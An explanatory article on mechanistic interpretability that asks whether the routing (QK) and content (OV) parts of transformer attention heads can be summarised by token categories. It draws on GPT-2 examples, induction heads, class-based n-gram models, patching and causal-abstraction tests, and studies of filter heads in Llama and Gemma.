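# Can attention heads be summarised by token categories? Routing and content compared

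## What do the routing and content parts of an attention head do?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head does this in two separable steps. It gives each earlier position a weight, which is the routing part, and then writes something derived from the positions with high weight, which is the content part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study both parts. They could in principle tabulate each part token by token, but the tables would have billions of entries. They are therefore interested in a much smaller table over categories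 of tokens, such as names, punctuation or fruits, and in how much information it would lose.

### From tokens to predictions

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, internal vectors of 768 numbers, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

The model looks up each input token's vector in the embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of an attention block, whose heads run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting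 number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

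Since every block only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each head and each MLP, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full.

### One head, step by step

Each head has four learned matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a 768-number vector to 64 numbers, and $W_O$ expands 64 numbers back to 768. The head dimension is 64 because 768 is divided among 12 heads. In what follows, $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position where the head writes (the destination), and $x_j$ is the residual stream at a position the head can read from (a source).

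1. It computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, at the destination and a key, $W_K x_j$, at every source. A mask hides all positions later than $i$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by 8, the square root of 64. The results are the attention scores.
3. It applies softmax to the scores. This yields weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one for each destination, and together these weights form the attention pattern.
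4. It computes a value, $W_V x_j$, at every source and averages the values using the weights.
5. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

The four matrices act only in pairs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore multiplied each pair out, which leaves two lines:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

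$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

$W_{QK}$ is the routing part, or QK circuit, and $W_{OV}$ is the content part, or OV circuit. For a given residual stream, $W_{QK}$ is the only part of the head that affects the attention pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the vector the head writes depends only on $W_{OV}$.

Elhage and colleagues support this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, without normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because softmax was the only non-linear step and the recorded patterns have replaced it. So if two destinations give the same weight to the same source, the head must write the same contribution from that source to both. This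 division is still the standard description of an attention head. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the QK unit as determining where to attend and the OV unit as determining what information the head transmits.

The two parts are mathematically separate, but training adjusts them together, and the equations don't determine whether they distinguish between tokens in the same way. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the content part of most heads largely copied, meaning that it raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to, while the routing part confined attention to tokens that could plausibly come next.

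### Tables the size of the vocabulary

The individual numbers in a residual vector have no fixed meaning, so neither $W_{QK}$ nor $W_{OV}$ is readable as it stands. Tokens are readable. In the first layer the residual stream is just the embedding (leaving position aside), and one can multiply the embedding and unembedding matrices in:

$$W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

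Both matrices have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of the routing matrix is the score between a destination token and a source token, before the division by 8. An entry of the content matrix is how much attending to a source token with full weight would change the logit of an output token. Later work adopted this interpretation. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) treats the two products as interaction matrices, with $W_{QK}$ encoding the attention between pairs of tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) treats each content entry as a score for how strongly the head promotes a target token when it attends to a source token.

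In GPT-2 small, each matrix has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, about 2.5 billion, and each of the model's 144 heads has two such matrices. Elhage and colleagues also had trouble with size in much smaller models. They considered the algorithm of a one-layer attention-only model fully explained, but wrote that "there's far too much there for one to hold the model in their head."

The entries are far from independent. Everything a head does passes through 64 numbers, so each matrix has rank at most 64, meaning it uses at most 64 independent directions. A 64-number query and a 64-number key for every token determine the whole routing matrix. These come to about 6.4 million numbers instead of 2.5 billion, and software can work with them without building the full table. This short form helps human readers less, because the 64 coordinates have no individual meaning either, and 64 dimensions leave ample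 room for every token in the vocabulary to have its own key. Whether tokens fall into a few groups therefore has to be checked, since low rank does not imply it.

The difficulty disappears with a tiny vocabulary. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on a vocabulary of eight tokens, six of them names, so each matrix has only 64 entries and can be plotted in full. In a model with a single head, the final marker token attends almost evenly to all tokens, so the routing part hardly distinguishes between them. The content part does distinguish every name, because each one strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers those of the other names.

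Softmax compares scores only within a single destination's row, and adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the attention pattern. Scores from different rows of the routing matrix are therefore not directly comparable, which affects any summary of the matrix. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put the scores on one scale.

### Reading a skip-trigram from the two matrices

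Elhage and colleagues use the term skip-trigram for a source token, a destination token and a predicted token in a one-layer attention-only model. In their example, "keep … in mind", the source is "keep" (somewhere earlier in the sentence), the destination is "in" (the current token), and the prediction is "mind".

In an example with invented numbers, the routing entry for destination "in" and source "keep" is high, and "keep" receives 0.6 of the attention after softmax. The content entry from "keep" to "mind" is 2.0. The head adds 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 to the logit of "mind", which makes "mind" about 3.3 times as likely as before relative to any token whose logit the head does not change.

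Suppose the same head also handles "keep … at bay", with a content entry of 1.5 from "keep" to "bay" and the same attention of 0.6 from "at" to "keep". At "at", the head correctly adds 0.9 to "bay", but it also adds 1.2 to "mind". At "in", it likewise adds 0.9 to "bay". Both errors occur because the content part doesn't depend on the destination token. A head that promotes the two real idioms must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it represents a relation between three tokens as a product of two pairwise relations, one between source and destination and one between source and output. Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and found them frequently in their models. Other parts of the model can offset the error. For instance, the direct path from embedding to unembedding captures which tokens tend to follow a given token.

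Single entries also leave out competition for attention. Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight on "keep" depends on the scores of every other visible token, and a high-scoring token elsewhere in the sentence can nearly cancel a skip-trigram's effect. A head can therefore express more than a list of skip-trigrams would suggest. Adhikari's models saw a prompt in which one name occurs twice and another occurs once, and had to predict the name that occurs once. Adhikari describes this task as beyond bigrams and skip-grams. The one-head model split its probability about evenly between the two names, but a single layer with two heads reached perfect accuracy on all 60 possible prompts.

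### Induction heads

Induction heads are the standard example of two heads working together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) assigns the matching to the QK circuit and the copying to the OV circuit.

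In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "sat" then holds information about "cat" as well as "sat". In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "sat" partly from the information about "cat", while its query at the second "cat" reflects the current token. The query and key match, so the attention score is high and the content part copies "sat" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of an earlier head enters the keys of a later one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer cannot do this because the positions of "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information.

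Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless. The heads still attended where the theory predicted, regardless of what the tokens were. A table of categories fits this result poorly, because it might put "apple" and "pear" in the same row, while here "apple" has to match only "apple". Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads in large models also complete patterns between merely similar tokens, though their evidence for these heads' role is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

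Real models are also more complicated than the two-head account. After Elhage and colleagues corrected a software error in one of their diagrams, it showed two of the induction heads drawing on a further head that attends to the last several tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) says that probably every language model implements previous-token behaviour, but in the model it analyses, nearly all the heads of one layer seem at least weakly involved in it.

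### Where the token-to-token view stops being exact

The vocabulary-sized matrices exactly describe a head only in the first layer of a model without MLPs, and even there position and normalisation must be handled carefully.

GPT-2 adds position vectors to its embeddings, so an attention score contains position terms as well as a term for the two tokens. Zhang and colleagues note that current models typically use rotary position embeddings, which act on the queries and keys inside each head. The score for a pair of tokens then varies with the distance between them, so no single routing matrix covers every distance. Rotary embeddings don't affect the content part. Some heads attend almost entirely by position. When Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding, one of the two heads in the successful model kept its attention pattern.

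Layer normalisation rescales the residual vector before each block uses it. Most of the operation is a fixed linear step that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices, but it also divides the vector by its own standard deviation, which varies with the input. In the first layer, one can apply this division to every embedding in advance, though only approximately in GPT-2, where the position vector has already been added. In later layers, the divisor depends on the whole preceding text.

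Depth is the larger obstacle. A second-layer head reads a stream that already contains the output of other heads, as the trace of "cat" at the position of "sat" illustrates. MLPs, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters according to Elhage and colleagues, are non-linear and so cannot be included in a matrix product. Later MLPs do not affect a first-layer head's routing matrix, which involves only what comes before the head, but its content matrix runs all the way to the logits and therefore leaves out what later layers do with the vector the head writes. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* mentions two partial remedies from earlier work: passing the embeddings through the first MLP before computing the content matrix, and applying the final layer normalisation to the result.

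For deeper layers, researchers often replace tokens with features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a few active features in a very large set. Researchers also intervene on components to find out whether they matter. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to an average value and measures how the prediction changes. Patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to see its effect. Zhang and colleagues rate evidence from such interventions above evidence from correlation, but each component tested usually requires its own run, so the computation needed grows with the number of components.

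## What does it mean to summarise a head by token categories?

A category summary sorts the vocabulary into groups and describes a head by the groups alone. For the routing part it has two ingredients: a map $c$ that assigns each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary to one of $k$ categories, and a category table $B$ with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. The score between a destination token $q$ and a source token $s$ then becomes the table entry for their categories:

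$$\text{score}(q, s) \approx B[c(q),\, c(s)]$$

If "a" is a determiner and "cat" is a noun, the score of "cat" at "a" is the entry for determiner and noun, and "dog", also a noun, gets the same score. The two sides can use different maps from tokens to categories, since a head might need fine distinctions among the tokens it attends to and almost none among the tokens it attends from.

The content part also has two sides, the token read and the tokens promoted. Grouping the tokens read makes the head write the same vector for every member of a category. Grouping the tokens promoted makes it raise the logits of all members of a category by the same amount. The choice between them matters. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) passed tokens through the content parts of several heads in layer 16 and listed the ten output tokens each one promoted most.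 One head turned an object into its superclass, and another tended to copy its input. If the superclass head maps both "apple" and "pear" to "fruit", then grouping the tokens it reads loses little, but grouping the tokens it promotes would make it promote every token in the same category as "fruit" equally. Either grouping would misdescribe the copying head, because the token it promotes depends on the exact token it reads.

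In GPT-2 small, a head's full routing matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and its rank-64 form has 6.4 million numbers. A summary with 50 categories has a table of 2,500 entries and a category label for each of the 50,257 tokens, so most of the summary is the list of labels. A reader can skip the list and study only the table if the categories have familiar names, such as punctuation or first names, but if the categories are arbitrary sets, the list needs explaining.

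A single map also puts each token in exactly one category, which is awkward when tokens share some properties but not others. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copied some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. To describe such a head, the map needs a separate category for every combination of the three, so the number of categories multiplies.

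### Class-based n-gram models

Language modellers tried this form of summary long before transformers. An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, sorted the vocabulary into classes and let the classes predict each other. For pairs of words, their formula is

$$\Pr(w_2 \mid w_1) = \Pr(c_2 \mid c_1)\,\Pr(w_2 \mid c_2)$$

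where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the classes of $w_1$ and $w_2$. For longer histories, the first factor depends on the classes of all the preceding words in the window. With $C$ classes, the pair model has $C^2 - 1 + V - C$ free parameters instead of $V^2 - 1$. Their vocabulary had 260,741 entries and they used 1,000 classes, so the count falls from 68 billion to about 1.26 million.

They derived the classes from text rather than from a grammar. Their algorithm starts with every word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information between neighbouring classes, a measure of how well one class predicts the next. The full vocabulary was too large for this, so they started with the 1,000 most frequent words and added the others one at a time. The resulting classes included the days of the week, the months and common first names, as well as one made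 up of "that" and its misspellings "tha" and "theat". Some randomly chosen classes made less sense, including one that combined "Minister" with "mover".

Brown and colleagues compared three-word models by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the words of a test text (lower is better). The word model scored 244. The class model scored 271, about 11 percent worse, but used a third of the storage. A mixture of the two scored 236, because the classes supply estimates for word sequences that are missing from the training text. Brown and colleagues expected 14.7 percent of the three-word sequences in new text to be unseen, but only 3.8 percent of the three-class sequences. An attention head already has a score for every pair of tokens, so summarising it by categories can't bring a similar gain, and the best possible result is a small loss.

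The factor $\Pr(w_2 \mid c_2)$ separates members of a class only by their overall frequency. If one takes logarithms, the formula becomes a category table plus one number for each predicted word. The same addition works for routing:

$$\text{score}(q, s) \approx B[c(q),\, c(s)] + b(s)$$

This costs another 50,257 numbers and lets "cat" outscore "dog", although by the same margin at every destination.

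### Low rank, sparsity, grouping and short rules

A large matrix can be simple in several ways, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. It can have low rank. It can be sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, so a list of the exceptions describes it. It can be grouped, meaning that tokens in the same category have identical rows and columns. Or it can have a short rule, meaning that we can state in one sentence how to compute any entry. The examples below show how a matrix can be simple in one of these ways but not in another.

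| Routing matrix | Rank | Mostly zeros | Exact 50-category table | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the destination is punctuation and the source is a name, otherwise 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokens sorted at random into 50 categories, with arbitrary table entries | up to 50 | no | yes | no |
| An arbitrary number for the destination times an arbitrary number for the source | 1 | no | no | no |
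| 500 arbitrary pairs of tokens score 1, all others 0 | up to 500 | yes | no | no |
| 1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0 | 50,257 | yes | no | yes |

Of these properties, only grouping into a few categories guarantees another, which is low rank. A matrix grouped into $k$ categories has at most $k$ different rows, so its rank is at most $k$. A low-rank matrix doesn't have to group tokens this way. For example, the outer product of two nonzero vectors has rank 1, but every token can have a different row. Work on compressing a head's keys or values often measures how many directions they use, but a small number doesn't show that they group tokens into categories.

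Existing ways of reading the matrices rely on other kinds of simplicity and do not require tokens to be interchangeable. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* inspects the highest-scoring pairs of tokens in the matrices of GPT-2 medium, because a sorted list of 50,000 tokens is too long to read. This works well if only a few large entries matter. The paper also splits each matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, called subheads, and reads each piece as a pair of lists over the vocabulary. This second method relies on the matrices having low rank.

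### Why a category table fails on "same token"

An induction head has to match a token with an earlier copy of itself. The ideal matrix for this is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. We can calculate exactly how much of the identity matrix a category table can capture.

Suppose category $a$ has $n_a$ members. The table entry that minimises the squared error for a pair of categories is the average of the matrix over that block. A block between two different categories contains only zeros, so its average is zero. The block of category $a$ with itself has $n_a^2$ entries, of which $n_a$ are ones, so its average is $1/n_a$. The squared entries of the summary then add up to

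$$\sum_{a=1}^{k} n_a^2 \left(\frac{1}{n_a}\right)^2 = k$$

The squared entries of the identity matrix add up to $V$, the vocabulary size. Because block averages are a least-squares fit, a table with $k$ categories leaves a squared error of $V - k$ and captures a fraction $k/V$ of the total. For 50 categories and GPT-2's vocabulary, this is 50/50,257, or about 0.1 percent. The sizes and members of the categories cancel out, so the fraction is the same for any grouping into $k$ categories. Capturing half of the total would take about 25,000 categories.

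One objection to this calculation is that a head with 64 dimensions can't hold an identity matrix of this size either. The best rank-64 approximation captures only 64/50,257 of it, or 0.13 percent, so by this measure the real head is hardly better than the table. But a head doesn't need to reproduce the zeros and ones, as long as it gives the matching token a higher score than the others.

Ranking is much easier. Suppose each token gets a random direction of length 1 in 64 dimensions, used as both its query and its key. Each token scores 1 with itself. Its scores with the other 50,256 tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/8, and the highest is usually around 0.5, so every token's highest score is with itself. As an approximation of the identity matrix, this score matrix has a squared error about 785 times the sum of the identity's squared entries. Yet if its scores are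 multiplied by 20, softmax gives a matching token over 99.9 percent of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens.

A category table also fails the ranking test, because it gives every token in a category the same score. With 50 categories of equal size, "cat" would tie with about a thousand other tokens. Squared error therefore explains the low-rank head's apparent failure but not the table's. *Copy Suppression* (2023) applied a ranking measure to the content matrix of a head that lowers the probability of the tokens it attends to. In 78.24 percent of token pairs with strong attention in real text, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

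"Same token" is nevertheless a very short rule, and one extra number would be enough to add it to a category table:

$$\text{score}(q, s) \approx B[c(q),\, c(s)] + \beta\,[q = s]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. So a head can be easy to describe in words even if no table of categories alone can describe it.

### Why routing may tolerate grouping better

A category table has to predict where a head will read in any text, while a plot of its attention map shows only where it read in one. Researchers often regard routing as the easier half of a head to understand. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention map already legible because it can be plotted, and calls the values the opaque half. Softmax gives a better reason than plotting to expect that routing can still be predicted after tokens are grouped into categories.

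If a summary adds an error $\delta_j$ to the score of each source $j$, the new attention weight is

$$A'_j = \frac{A_j\, e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_l A_l\, e^{\delta_l}}$$

Equal errors across a row cancel, so only differences between the errors matter. The sum runs only over tokens in the visible text, so a table can fail to distinguish "cat" from thousands of absent nouns without changing the pattern. If subtracting a common constant leaves every error at most $\varepsilon$ in size, each weight changes by a factor between $e^{-2\varepsilon}$ and $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

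Take the context "the cat a", with the head at "a", and suppose the category scores are 4 for a noun and 1 for a determiner (invented numbers, after the division by 8). The weight on "cat" is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 2e^{1}} = \frac{54.6}{60.0} = 0.909$$

If the head's own score for "cat" is 4.2, the true weight is 0.925. The summary loses the distinction between nouns, but this hardly matters here because the text contains only one noun.

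Differences within a category matter more when the text has two nouns. In "the cat the dog a", the category table gives "cat" and "dog" weights of 0.465 each, but if the head's own scores are 4.2 and 3.8, the true weights are 0.558 and 0.374. A table of categories therefore works best where a head picks out one category from a text that contains few members of it. Softmax can also enlarge errors because it exponentiates the scores, so a within-category error of 3 changes the ratio between two weights by a factor of 20.

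Now suppose the content part copies. Reading "cat" with full attention adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and nothing to that of "dog", while reading "dog" does the reverse. If we replace both tokens with their average, reading either adds 1.5 to both logits. With 0.909 of the attention on "cat", the original head multiplies the probability of "cat" relative to "dog" by about 15, while the averaged head leaves that ratio unchanged. In a category of 1,000 nouns, reading any noun with full attention would add only 0.003 to the logit of each.

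As with routing, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the content part's effect after the softmax. Unlike in routing, all 50,257 tokens compete at the output, including every other noun. Grouping tokens by category therefore does the most damage when the content part has to promote one specific token, while a head that only promotes nouns in general would lose little. How many heads depend on a token's identity has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the softmax.

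### How to test a summary

The simplest test is variance explained, the share of the variance in the token-by-token matrix that remains when each block is replaced by its average. For a routing matrix, one should first subtract each row's average. Otherwise, a matrix where each destination gives every source the same score could do well on the test if the categories group destinations with similar scores, even though attention is uniform in every row. Pairs should also be weighted by how often they occur in real text, because most of the 2.5 billion rarely or never do, and an unweighted average counts them as much as "the" and "cat". A random grouping with categories of the same sizes provides a baseline.

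Variance explained measures the fit to a matrix and ignores its effect on the model's predictions. The substitution test measures that effect. In one part of one head only, it replaces each token's vector by the average of its category:

1. To test routing, compute the head's queries and keys from the category averages, and its values from the original vectors.
2. To test content, keep the attention pattern from the original run and compute only the values from the category averages.
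3. In either case, run the rest of the model as usual and record how much its predictions worsen.

The test uses exactly the table described above, because a score is linear in each of its two vectors, and so the score between two category averages equals the average score over all pairs of their members. For the content part, the replacement groups only the tokens the head reads. Grouping the tokens it promotes as well requires averaging the head's effects on the logits within each category.

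A head that contributes nothing would pass this test trivially, so the increase in loss should be compared with the increase from ablating the head in the same run. If the model's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.10 without the head and 3.02 with the substitution, the table has preserved 80 percent of the head's contribution. In later layers, the vector at "cat" also holds information about the preceding words, and averaging over all nouns removes that information along with the identity of "cat". A fairer comparison first replaces each vector with the average for its own token across many texts, then with the average for its category. Only the loss added by the second replacement is due to grouping.

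Adhikari's experiment, which gave six names one averaged embedding, comes close to a substitution test with a single category. A rule can also replace a table. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a small model that continues numerical sequences, in which the routing matrices of five second-layer heads resembled the identity matrix. Replacing those matrices with a stand-in for the identity left the mean squared error at 0.0001. This is direct evidence for a short rule, though the model's inputs are vectors of numbers rather than words.

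Patching can separate a head's routing from its content without a summary. Pattern-only patching replaces a head's attention pattern with the one from another run and keeps its values, while OV-only patching replaces what the head writes from each source and keeps its pattern. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used both on Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request for one of two words, neither of which was correct. They measured how the model's preference between the words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, then scored how closely each patch reproduced that shift, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement.

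For representative heads, OV-only patching scored 0.88 and pattern-only patching 0.35 when all the Bs came first. The scores were 0.92 and 0.12 when the symbols alternated, and 0.85 and 0.18 when they were shuffled. Pattern-only patching scored higher only when all the Cs came first, with 0.72 against 0.61 for OV-only patching. The two scores add up to more than 1 in every case, and the paper warns against treating them as an additive split. These experiments changed the number of Bs and Cs, so they don't test whether heads work by token category. An experimenter could test that by swapping "cat" for "dog" between runs. If routing treats nouns alike, the pattern-only patch should change almost nothing, and any effect of the OV-only patch would show that the content part distinguishes the two words.

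Causal abstraction gives such tests a formal standard: interventions on a detailed causal model, here the network, must agree with interventions on a simpler one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states this condition using three maps, which translate inputs, variable values and interventions from one model to the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks the simplification into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. A category map performs the last of these, turning the values "cat", "dog" and "horse" into the single value "noun".

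The matching experiment is an interchange intervention, a patch whose result the simpler model predicts in advance. For example, one can replace the key at "cat" in one text with the key computed at "dog" in another. A category table predicts no change in the attention pattern, because both words are nouns. If the inserted key comes from a verb, the table predicts that the score will change to the entry for verbs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the simpler model is an exact abstraction at 100 percent accuracy and an approximate one below that, with the percentage giving the degree of approximation. A single noun with an unusual key would be enough for a head to fail the exact standard, so in practice the useful result is the percentage, along with a list of the tokens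 responsible for the failures.

### One grouping for both parts

If the same categories described both which tokens a head attends to and what it writes, one list of labels would be enough to describe the whole head. A brief search found no published study that tested this by applying one grouping of tokens to both the attention and the output of the same heads in a trained language model, but one may exist. Two studies of much simpler models come close to this test.

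Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer with four heads to multiply two numbers modulo 165. Because 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the numbers 0 to 164 fall into eight classes according to their greatest common divisor with 165. When Chen and colleagues sorted the inputs by class, one head's attention pattern showed blocks that lined up with the class boundaries, while the other three heads showed finer patterns within the classes. The class-sensitive head's content matrix was close to low rank, with 4 of its 32 available directions accounting for 95 percent of the variance. Its leading directions aligned with those that the embeddings of each class occupy.

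The routing result looks like a category table. The content result is weaker evidence for such a table, because a class can occupy its own few directions and still have a different vector for every member. The largest class has 80 numbers, and the model must distinguish them to compute the product correctly. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave ablation and patching to future work.

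Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, generated artificial documents from ten topics, each with its own words, and studied how a one-layer transformer learns to fill in masked words. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the best value matrix has larger entries on average between words of the same topic. With that matrix fixed, the best attention weights are also higher for the same word and other words of its topic than for words of different topics. Attention showed the same ordering in experiments that trained all the matrices together. Words were therefore grouped by topic in both the value matrix and the attention weights, but the documents had no other structure to learn.

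Higher averages within a topic don't make its words interchangeable. An identity matrix has a higher average within each category ($1/n_a$) than between categories (zero), yet no two of its rows are the same. When only the model's embeddings are trained, a purely diagonal pattern is one of the optimal solutions.

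## When does a head choose where to look by category?

Suppose a language model reads "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", then a request for the fruit, then "Answer:". It has to find "Peach", and a table that sorted words into fruits, vehicles and so on could predict which position it should attend to. Some heads in trained models do route by category like this, but the token they attend from usually has no useful category of its own. Sometimes the category of the token they attend to also depends on the surrounding text, which a fixed map from tokens to categories can't represent.

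### Moving a request from one list to another

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied prompts of this kind, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They found heads in the middle layers that attend from the colon after "Answer" to the one item that fits the request, and named them filter heads. An attention plot doesn't show what made a head attend to "Peach", so they ran a patching experiment with two prompts. The source prompt asks for a fruit, and the destination prompt asks for a vehicle. The destination list also contains a fruit, but it shares no items with the source list.

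1. Run the source prompt and save the head's query vector at the colon.
2. Run the destination prompt. The head attends to the vehicle.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but replace the head's query at the colon with the saved one.

In the third run the head attends to the fruit in the destination list. The keys still come from that list and only the query has changed, so the query must carry something like "is a fruit". The experiment saves the query before the model applies its rotary position embedding, which suggests that these heads depend little on position.

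Patching one head was often too weak to change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. Sharma and colleagues therefore used 1,024 examples to learn which heads to patch together, with a penalty that kept the set small. This left 79 heads, fewer than 2 percent of the total. They then patched all 79 at once in 512 examples that the model normally answers correctly, and the fruit became the most probable item in the destination list in 86.3 percent of them. Patching 79 random heads or 79 induction heads never had this effect.

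The saved query might encode the source prompt's answer instead of the category. If that answer was "Plum", the query could match "Apple" better than "Watch" because plums resemble apples. To rule this out, Sharma and colleagues used source prompts whose lists contained no item from the requested category, so there was no answer to encode. The patch still succeeded in 80 percent of cases (410 of 512). They also added together the queries for two categories, and in 65 percent of cases the model then selected an item that fitted either request.

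The query also carries some information besides the category. In some failed cases, the model chose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer, for example the third item in both lists. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt that put the answer in different positions raised success by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the 86.3 percent figure includes this step.

To test how much the model relies on these heads, Sharma and colleagues ablated them by letting them read only the marker at the beginning of the text when the model was about to answer. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 22.5 percent, but only to 99.6 percent when they did the same to random heads. Accuracy at finding the first or last item of a category fell just as badly when they ablated the heads identified for those tasks. However, it stayed at 89.8 percent for counting the members of a category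 and 98.6 percent for checking whether the list contained any. So the model can also use categories without routing through these heads.

### How far the routing generalises

Sharma and colleagues identified the heads using only types of object, such as fruits and vehicles, then tested the same heads on other properties. The table gives the patch's success rate in Llama-3.3-70B and in Gemma-27B, where they repeated the search for heads.

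| Requested property | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Profession of a person | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Nationality of a person | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| Rhyme with a given word | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The result for professions matters because "actor" is not a category of tokens. "Clint Eastwood" is several tokens long, and none of them means "actor", so earlier layers have to combine them and retrieve information about him. The lower scores for nationality and landmarks may mean that this recall is incomplete by the time the filter heads read the item. When Sharma and colleagues put "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list, success in Llama rose from 50.4 to 62.5 percent, and a similar line about landmarks raised it from 57.6 to 67.0 percent. These heads hardly respond to rhyme, which depends on sound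 rather than meaning.

The wording and layout of the prompt matter much less. In Gemma, queries moved between prompts in different languages (English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai) worked 76 to 85 percent of the time. Queries moved between a one-line list and a bulleted list worked about 81 to 83 percent of the time. Llama's score stayed close to 80 percent with seven wrong items in the list. Smaller models also have these heads, with success rates of 82.6 percent for objects in Llama-8B and 85.6 percent in Gemma-9B, but transfer between different tasks was slightly weaker there.

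### The item's category and the requested category

The match also depends on the keys. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues patched in the query for "fruit" and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3 percent of cases, so the head was responding to the information in the two items' keys.

This information comes from the items and not from the rest of the prompt. When the question follows the list, the items' vectors can't contain information about the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's vectors, in every layer, with vectors for the same item taken from an unrelated text, and the model still answered correctly 96.1 percent of the time. A fixed map from items to categories is therefore a reasonable description of the items' role, although an item may be a name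 of several tokens.

The same map does not work for the destination token. The head always attends from a colon, whether the requested item is a fruit or a vehicle. A table over token categories has one row for the colon, so it predicts the same scores for both requests. The table that fits has a row for each requested category and a column for each item category, with its highest entries where the two categories match. Its columns could come from a word list, but the model has to compute the row from the question.

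Even for this table, the evidence supports only part of a category summary. The patching score measures whether the right item ranks above the others, and each prompt calls for a single item. A head could score one fruit much higher than another and still pass, as long as both scored above the vehicles.

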